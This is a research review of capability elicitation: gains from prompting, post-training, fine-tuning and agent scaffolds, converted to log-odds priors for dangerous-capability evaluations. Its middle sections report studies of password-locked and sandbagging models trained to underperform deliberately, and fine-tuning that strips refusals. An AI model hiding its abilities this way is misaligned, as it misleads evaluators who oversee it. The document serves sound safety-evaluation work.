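Training appears to have already given strong models most of the gain in mathematics that once came from prompting. Worked examples have most clearly lost their effect. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent models scored highest in most settings when the prompt had no examples, regardless of how the researchers chose the examples or how many they used. The examples still showed the model how to lay out its answer.

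The instruction to think step by step, used alone, has a weaker record than its reputation. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce several prompting effects. With results from all models pooled, chain of thought raised scores by at most 2.78 points on any benchmark, and that gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Training that makes models reason step by step without being told to can't fully explain the small gains, because scores hardly changed even where the instruction made short answers much longer.

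*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K across three OpenAI models. One gave only the question, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third, called Sculpting, added strict rules such as a ban on using outside common sense.

| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Sculpting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
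| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | – | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The five-point gains are weak evidence. Even if the step-by-step prompt had fixed five problems and spoiled none, a result that one-sided would occur by luck alone about 6% of the time. Khan ran each problem only once, and the GPT-5 label is dated ten months before OpenAI released the model, so there is some doubt about which version Khan tested.

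The reversal on GPT-5 rests on a much larger sample. The rules that kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions led GPT-5 to read questions too literally, which lowered its performance by 0.52 in log-odds. A tester who reuses an older model's best prompt on a newer model can therefore underestimate what the newer model can do, and a later user can recover the difference by deleting the prompt.

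An average effect near zero can hide large gains and losses. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) describes a test of spatial reasoning with several levels. On one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from about 10% to 43%, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points. On another, most of the open-weight models lost between 14 and 27 points. Much of that loss came from formatting, because the test required answers in JSON, a strict data format, and the extra reasoning used up the space the answer needed. The share of Mistral-7B's answers in valid JSON fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. A longer output limit might well have changed the measured effect, so a record of past gains should include a case like this only if it also gives the output limit.

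Step-by-step prompting also seems to help only when a model already has some ability at the task. *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science questions, includes a trial of this prompting on ten models without special training in reasoning. Weak models did not improve substantially, and strong models still missed most of the questions they had missed before.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports 12–44% higher accuracy across 20 models from a prompt that assigns the model an expert role and asks it to reason, with the largest gains on arithmetic. The result disagrees with the other tests, and the prompt's designers ran the comparison themselves, so it deserves less weight until someone else repeats it. Still, it is a reason not to set the probability of a large prompting gain at zero.

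Chain of thought still matters, but the measured score now includes its benefit, which used to be part of the headroom. How useful the old cases still are for comparison is a separate question about the choice of reference class.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Models acquire such habits mainly through post-training, the further training a developer does after the main run (pretraining). METR's March 2024 experiment with GPT-4 measured how much post-training adds for agents. The main scores were 5% for the base model, 30% for the June 2023 release and 38% after METR's own improvements.

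The 25-point rise is about as large as the improvement METR saw when it put GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the previous generation, inside its best scaffold. In log-odds it is 2.10. METR's own additions were worth 0.36. They came in stages:

1. a switch to OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools;
2. new tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning, with adjusted prompts;
3. the second model that chose among proposed actions, known as a reward model, which had learned from 8,947 human ratings.

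The 95% margins of error were ±2 points for the base model and ±6 points for each of the other two scores. If those last two scores were independent, the interval for METR's log-odds gain would run from about zero to 0.74. The interval should be narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks, but it should also be wider because the tasks came from only 12 families, and tasks within a family tend to succeed or fail together.

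METR may have overestimated the gains because the base model was given little prompting and because of how METR chose some tasks. But METR also listed reasons why it may have underestimated them. OpenAI's service allowed only a restricted kind of fine-tuning, and METR did not train the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also mostly harmless, and many involved question answering. OpenAI had probably already optimised its model for such work, so dangerous tasks may have had more easy gains left.

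METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, although it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The experiment used GPT-4, which came before developers trained models to reason at length. The null result is also two years old and comes from one team's toolkit, so it is weak support for a prior about current models.

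### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

METR studied one model closely, whereas *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands of models in far less detail. It combines about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, mostly of open-weight models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it examines how high post-trained models score given the computation used to pretrain the base model.

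Their answer is a curve that 98% of models should fall below. If *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, the curve is:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *βz*))

The parameter *y*₀ is the floor, *L* is the height of the rise, and *a* and *β* set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The maximum score was not used because freak results turn up in every model family. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of pretraining, the curve is at 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

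A curve like this offers another way to set a prior. A hypothetical model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations that scores 40% on the hardest MATH problems would be 14 points, or 0.56 in log-odds, below the curve. That gap is an estimate of how much the model could gain from better post-training with existing methods.

The estimate holds up fairly well over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, with cut-offs running from June 2024 to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve came within two points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models are meant to exceed the curve, though, so an error of two points could double that share, and those are the models an evaluator cares about. A longer check is more reassuring, because the curves fitted to the old leaderboard still lay above the best scores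 among 2,400 other models released up to March 2026, with the main exceptions on the hardest MATH problems.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures compare different base models, and newer small models may have had much more pretraining than older ones, so the rise doesn't measure any single model's headroom. It is still a reason not to use an old curve for reasoning tasks.

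The gap between base and post-trained models follows the pattern Sprague and colleagues found for prompts. Base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. Post-training seems to add little knowledge but greatly improve models' ability to use what they know.

The curve reflects what the people who fine-tuned these models tried, so Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an underrepresented recipe could exceed it. Leaked test answers would make the curve too high. The researchers checked for leaks on a 2025 mathematics competition and found a small rise that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but they do not rule out modest contamination. None of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous capability.

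### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI directly measured the dangerous capabilities of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

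In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, but much of the gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of written questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert score of about 20%. Most of the remaining improvement came from using a web browser. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

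The hacking tests revealed almost no hidden ability. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level competition problems, but the gain was within the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every version scored zero without hints. Other methods, including a different kind of fine-tuning, added at most four points. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively as an agent. Its failures were mostly general, such as mismanaging time or giving up on promising ideas.

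Across both fields, the fine-tuned model beat o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, on only one of the company's own tests, by one point. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it helped to justify the release. Wallace and colleagues also say that their scaffolds were basic and their training data limited, so they may have missed some of the model's capability.

Together with METR's result, this gives two cases in which a strong effort on a competently post-trained model produced only a small gain on agent tasks. But each team had to guess at its model's maximum capability, so a small gain might mean that little improvement was possible or that the team failed to find it.

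### When researchers know what is hidden

Researchers can remove that ambiguity by building a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a password appears in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ceiling, which they then tried to reach by fine-tuning without the password.

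A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On programming and mathematics, a single worked answer often did so, and 512 answers did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a model can learn less from a single letter than from a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

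Training did not always recover the full hidden capability. On a task that asked models to explain bugs in code, fine-tuning on reference answers left scores well below the ceiling. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model produced scores above that model's own but often far below the hidden level, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a published evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When they had no demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. That worked when the locked model sometimes got answers right but failed when it almost never did, because there was too little to reward.

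In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One correct demonstration of the test task restored the full score of every model they had trained to underperform. Training on other tasks did not do this, and neither did training the models to stop refusing.

These experiments suggest that testers who can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of a task will probably recover most of what a better prompt could have brought out, which supports a low prior estimate of further gains from prompting in that case. Good demonstrations are hardest to get where they matter most, on tasks where the model may be better than anyone available to demonstrate.

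The experiments may also overstate how well fine-tuning recovers hidden skills. Greenblatt's team deliberately trained its models to be good at the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to recover than a neglected one would be. In a small-scale test, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could elicit, so it doesn't measure what a scaffold or a long training run would add.

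Taylor's team found that fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The training may have taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing abilities that training reveals from those it teaches. Hidden headroom includes both, but the distinction matters for forecasting because an ability that appears after four examples should gain little from a larger budget, while a taught skill may keep improving as an attacker spends more.

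### Size and spread by type of gain

The table below gives the log-odds gains that can be calculated from the scores in this record. The last column applies each gain to the invented model that solved 20% of its hacking tasks and had an alarm threshold of 50%.

| Change | Source | Score | Log-odds gain | The 20% model would reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought against immediate answers; symbolic tasks, mathematics, logic | Sprague and colleagues | 45.5% to 56.9% | 0.46 | 28% |
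| The same, all other tasks | Sprague and colleagues | 56.1% to 56.8% | 0.03 | 20% |
| Step-by-step instruction, GPT-4o, word problems | Khan | 88% to 93% | 0.59 | 31% |
| Elaborate rules in place of a simple instruction, GPT-5 | Khan | 96.36% to 94.00% | −0.52 | 13% |
| Reasoning prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one level of a spatial test | *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* | 10.2% to 42.7% | 1.88 | 62% |
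| Developer's post-training, GPT-4 | METR | 5% to 30% | 2.10 | 67% |
| Testers' tools, prompts and reward model, GPT-4 | METR | 30% to 38% | 0.36 | 26% |

Only two of the seven changes would raise the model above the threshold. One is a developer's first thorough post-training, which any released model has already had. The other is a prompt that happened to help one model on one level of one test, and similar prompts lowered the scores of several other models.

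Prompting gains on current models therefore centre near zero, with a spread of roughly half a unit either way and a few much larger effects. Further fine-tuning of a well-trained model has added little on agent tasks, but it can restore a lot of capability at once when the model has been refusing or holding back. Evaluators should therefore estimate the probability of those two conditions separately. The average of the seven gains is 0.70, which would raise the 20% model to 33%, but it includes a developer upgrade as well as gains that users could find.

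## Gains from scaffolds, tools and more computation

A language model retains no information between calls, so at each step its scaffold sends it a prompt containing the scaffold's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the task so far. If the reply requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

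Changing a scaffold, the software around a model, can raise a score for several different reasons. A new tool lets the model do something it could not do before, such as run the program it is trying to break. Better memory management prevents some failures. The history of a long task can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, so many scaffolds replace older steps with a summary, which is called compaction. Retries, parallel attempts and extra model calls that pick the best candidate also help, but they use more computation.

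A scaffold can even do part of the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100 with it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The team then left those decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models now scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Both changes were needed to separate the models properly. A score obtained with the original scaffold is therefore evidence about the whole system and says very little about the model. It still matters for safety, because an attacker can write the same script.

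### The large gains

Project Naptime's gain with GPT-4 Turbo is still far larger than any other in the record. Later gains start from better scaffolds and are smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software-engineering problems, with a standardised scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took both scores from a vendor's leaderboard in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They note that the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all used SEAL, about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from the change of scaffold. They do not report how many tokens were used for each score, so part of the 9.5-point gain may come from a larger token budget.

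A much-quoted pair of scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less reliable. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs that human reviewers had checked. They used a deliberately simple scaffold, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public leaderboard entry they knew used the model scored 62.2%. Later work has cited the 29-point difference as the elicitation gap of a single model.

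The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores may not come from the same model. Anthropic refers in its post about the benchmark to "the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so the name covers at least two sets of weights, and Pimpale and colleagues give only the name for both scores. If the leaderboard team used the update and the 33% came from the original, the difference includes a developer upgrade. Until someone establishes the versions, the pair does not meet the requirement of identical weights. Even if the weights were identical, the difference would have several causes, because the best entries on such leaderboards typically use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug and for writing a test.

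In the same paper, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 under weak and strong elicitation. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong. For Cybench, a set of security tasks, they were 55% and 66%, and the paper attributes the narrower gap to how little effort anyone had put into eliciting Cybench performance. A small gap between scaffolds on a dangerous task such as hacking may therefore only mean that few people have tried to elicit better performance.

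### Comparisons that found little

Claude Code also did not improve the same Claude Opus 4.5's results in another test. METR's February 2026 comparison, which found no advantage for the developers' own scaffolds, tested Claude Code against ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also tested OpenAI's Codex against Triframe, in which one model call gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR resampled its data many times (bootstrapping) and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

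METR checked two ways in which it might have treated the specialised scaffolds unfairly. It read the runs in which they did much worse than its default scaffolds, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. It also suspected that Claude Code was running out of tokens, so it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The specialised scaffolds may still be at a disadvantage, because developers build Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

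The same scaffold gave the same model a gain of 9.5 points over SEAL and no gain over ReAct. The tasks differed, but so did the baseline, and a gain always depends on what the testers would otherwise have used. METR's defaults are a demanding baseline because METR can choose between them for each model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe.

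Agents also behave differently each time they run, and most published comparisons include only one run of each scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tests whether changing the scaffold moves a score more than rerunning the same scaffold. Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%.

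A test of 45 tasks can show little about any single model, since Liu and Han calculate that it detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Their stronger evidence comes from 445 other tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on one model, the interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

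The exceptions were large, and both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks. When one of the model's replies hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended because of the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the limit explaining the gap, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks and by less than 2 on the larger set.

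Liu and Han ran every agent offline because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Counting the resulting scores as an elicitation gain from the web tool would mistake copying for capability. Scores can also depend heavily on how a scaffold is connected to the benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

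Some scaffolds make a model's results more consistent without improving its best result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested agents on 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering, with three runs per task. Moving GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code from a shared scaffold to their developers' own scaffolds reduced the variation between runs but did not materially change the best of the three. A gain measured on single attempts may therefore shrink for an attacker who can try several times and keep the best result.

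### Every model with every scaffold

Comparing scaffolds on one model cannot show whether a scaffold works well in general or only suits that model. Grid studies run every model with every scaffold, which helps distinguish these cases. They also reduce selection bias because they report the poor combinations along with the good ones.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered his hypotheses and ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan, then used a fresh call to carry it out. Each model tried each question three times.

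The widest gap within one model was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This excludes runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace had planned to turn on the models' extended reasoning but left it off to control costs. A model that reasons at length may do on its own much of the planning that the structured scaffolds imposed, so the gap could well be smaller in normal use. The plain loop also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, so the gap does not measure the effect of the loop's structure alone.

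The gaps on GAIA were smaller for other models. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Noise alone would produce some gap between three equally good scaffolds, so gaps of this size are weak evidence of any effect. A scaffold can also hurt a model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions when its scaffold planned everything in advance, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

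*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of seven scaffolds and ten models on 274 general work tasks that give partial credit. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 with the Goose scaffold to 65.1 with OpenCode. These gaps exaggerate what a tester would lose, since few testers would pick the worst scaffold. Based on the published scores, a tester who chose one of the seven at random would on average score 2 to 3.5 points below the best scaffold for the nine models, and 12 points below it for Qwen3.8-27B.

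Even those shortfalls partly reflect luck, because each combination ran only once and the best-scoring scaffold may have won by chance. Yao and colleagues tested for this by choosing a scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and measuring the benefit on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all the models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The second measure is more useful, since a half-finished cyberattack may achieve nothing. An earlier version of the benchmark, from May 2026, reported a span of 23.8 points across six scaffolds. In the revised version, the overall averages of the seven scaffolds span 6.6 points.

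The two grids give mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. In Yao and colleagues' data, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Starace predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the most capable Anthropic model had the widest gap between scaffolds. The tasks, models and scaffolds all differ, so neither result refutes the other, but an evaluator cannot assume that gains from better scaffolds shrink as models improve.

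Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on agent benchmarks, usually with one general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that debugs its own code made the models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

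Their most striking result is that the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did, beyond what price and benchmark explained. They first predicted the log-odds of success from the price of the run and the benchmark, then added either the model or the scaffold, and the scaffold improved the prediction more. But stronger models tend to cost more, so price probably already accounted for some of the difference between models. The general-purpose scaffold is also a weak baseline on some tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with it and 68% with SWE-agent, a public coding scaffold.

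Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Much of that ratio comes from the study's design. The researchers picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and their minimal scaffold had no retries, no recovery from errors and no way of shortening a long history. Other choices can reverse the result. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark cited by Liu and Han, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. The gains from better scaffolds are more useful for setting a prior than these ratios, which depend heavily on what is compared. In Zhang and Xu's study, moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 points each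 for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6.

### A better method or a larger budget

A scaffold that makes more calls, keeps longer histories or retries after a failure raises scores partly by using more computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of that extra computation in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, mostly from the AI Security Institute (AISI), held one simple ReAct scaffold fixed and gave six models far more tokens than usual. They used compaction to keep long runs going and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt.

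| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Points gained from the larger budget | Points gained from repeated submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
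| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice. The two software benchmarks gained almost nothing from more tokens because testers already run them with large token budgets. The FrontierMath estimate uses only 12 problems, and its margin of error is about as large as the gain.

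The gains from repeated submission depend heavily on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25.2 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain is inflated, because the scoring rule counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, although the model did not know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

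Larger budgets generally help newer models more. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved harder tasks at large budgets and did so more reliably, so tests at a fixed, modest budget can underestimate ability by more with each generation. In a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task they can complete, using a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. The cap keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every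 attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its longer simulated attacks, and expects that performance would still rise with more.

Spending more can also bring no detectable gain. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode and passed 41 of 90 attempts to OpenCode's 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the cost is overhead, as Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Some better methods use less computation. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace's plain loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater averaged about 9 and the one that planned everything first averaged about 6.

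If the later score in a past case came from a run that used more tokens, the best remedy is to rerun the earlier scaffold with the larger budget. Evaluators rarely vary the budget alone, but METR did so when it increased Claude Code's token budget fourfold.

### Following one model through time

Nearly all of this evidence compares scaffolds that exist at the same time. A prior for hidden headroom needs evidence that follows one model as people find better ways to use it. The gap between today's scaffolds shows how much testers could lose by picking a poor one, but testers who try several and keep the best have already avoided most of that loss. The gap shows little about how much next year's scaffolds will add. Gundlach and colleagues state that their data cover too little time to show whether scaffolds have improved.

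*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest series of releases. The researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate did not improve significantly, and some early releases beat later ones, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Releases that mostly added features tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44), but other changes seem to have cancelled the benefit. Every harmful change that the researchers traced had passed the developers' automatic checks, because those checks tested the code and not the agent's performance.

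A test of fifty tasks would miss a modest improvement, and the series covers only one scaffold. Qwen Code also began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so its developers had probably inherited the easiest improvements before the first release. Liu and Han ran a similar check on Claude Code, a leading commercial scaffold. With Claude Opus 5, a release from a year earlier came within one task of the current version on the 45 hard tasks. A year of development had made no visible difference to a strong model, although a test this small could miss a gain of several points.

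Two other before-and-after results show gains, both on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and both in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' collection. In February 2026 the software company LangChain reported that a new prompt, extra control software and a step for checking the work had raised one model's score from 52.8% to 66.5%. An automated search for better scaffolds later raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. In both cases the people who built the scaffold also reported the gain. A scaffold tuned to one benchmark may also help less elsewhere, and LangChain's did worse with a different model.

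In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model's weights) completed a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the weights had changed, this gain is a developer upgrade, and searching for better scaffolds would not have revealed it in the first checkpoint.

The table converts the main comparisons to log-odds and applies each to the invented model, which starts at 20% and has an alarm threshold of 50%.

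| Comparison | Evidence | Score | Log-odds gain | The 20% model would reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Project Naptime's scaffold | Before and after | 5% to 71% | 3.84 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on harder GAIA questions, reasoning off | Cross-sectional | 56% to 84% | 1.42 | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple scaffold to best public one, version uncertain | Cross-sectional | 33% to 62.2% | 1.21 | 46% |
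| One model on Terminal-Bench, LangChain's changes | Before and after | 52.8% to 66.5% | 0.57 | 31% |
| GLM-5.1, minimal scaffold to full one | Cross-sectional | 52.5% to 65.5% | 0.54 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SEAL to Claude Code | Cross-sectional | 45.9% to 55.4% | 0.38 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, automated search | Before and after | 69.7% to 77.0% | 0.38 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5, year-old Claude Code to current release | Before and after | Within 1 task of 45 | Within 0.15 of zero | 18% to 22% |
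| Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent, average of four models | Cross-sectional | 0.2 points apart | About 0.01 | 20% |

The gains between 0.3 and 0.6 mostly come from replacing an ordinary or deliberately minimal scaffold with a thorough one, and they would leave the model well short of the threshold. They are similar in size to the 0.36 that METR added to GPT-4 with its own tools and prompts. Gains from replacing one mature scaffold with another cluster around zero. Of the three gains above 1, one was measured against a baseline with reasoning switched off and another against a deliberately simple scaffold. A prior for scaffold gains should therefore depend on the scaffold the testers used. A team that compared several strong scaffolds, at a budget where scores had stopped rising, can expect a small further gain from existing scaffolds. A team that ran a single plain loop under a tight token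 cap should allow a substantial probability of a gain above 1.

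## Which gains were recorded and which were not

Most of the gains described so far come from papers, leaderboards and company announcements, where techniques that work are far more likely to appear than techniques that fail. Publication bias is selection bias that occurs when a study's result affects whether it gets published. Psychologists have measured it using Registered Reports, studies that a journal agrees to publish whatever the result. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), one comparison found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

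The evidence from machine learning is cruder but supports the same conclusion. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article that both used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported that machine learning was faster and 4 that it was slower.

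### How filtering changes the average

Suppose researchers try many techniques on one model, and the true gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. About a third of the techniques do harm. If researchers publish only gains above 5 points, the cut-off lies *z* = (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and 27% of the techniques appear in print. Their average gain is:

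mean + standard deviation × *φ*(*z*) / (1 − *Φ*(*z*)) = 2 + 5 × 0.333 / 0.274 = 8.1

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and *Φ* is the share of its area below *z*. Averaging the published gains gives four times the true average.

Every published gain in this example is still real, and anyone who adopts those techniques will gain 8.1 points on average. When measurements are noisy, measured gains also depend on luck. The table adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to each measured gain and assumes the techniques' gains are independent.

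| Techniques | Average measured gain | Average gain if someone reruns them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Those that measured above 5 points | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| The one that measured highest out of 20 | 12.9 | 10.0 |

The published gains now contain 1.8 points of luck, and the gain of the apparent winner out of 20 contains 2.9. Real noise can be about this large. Liu and Han cite an experiment that repeated one agent's run on SWE-bench Verified ten times with nothing changed. The best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even when the model always chose its most likely next word. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team that runs ten useless prompts once each should expect the best one to beat the baseline's long-run average by about 2.3 points.

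### What an attacker can choose

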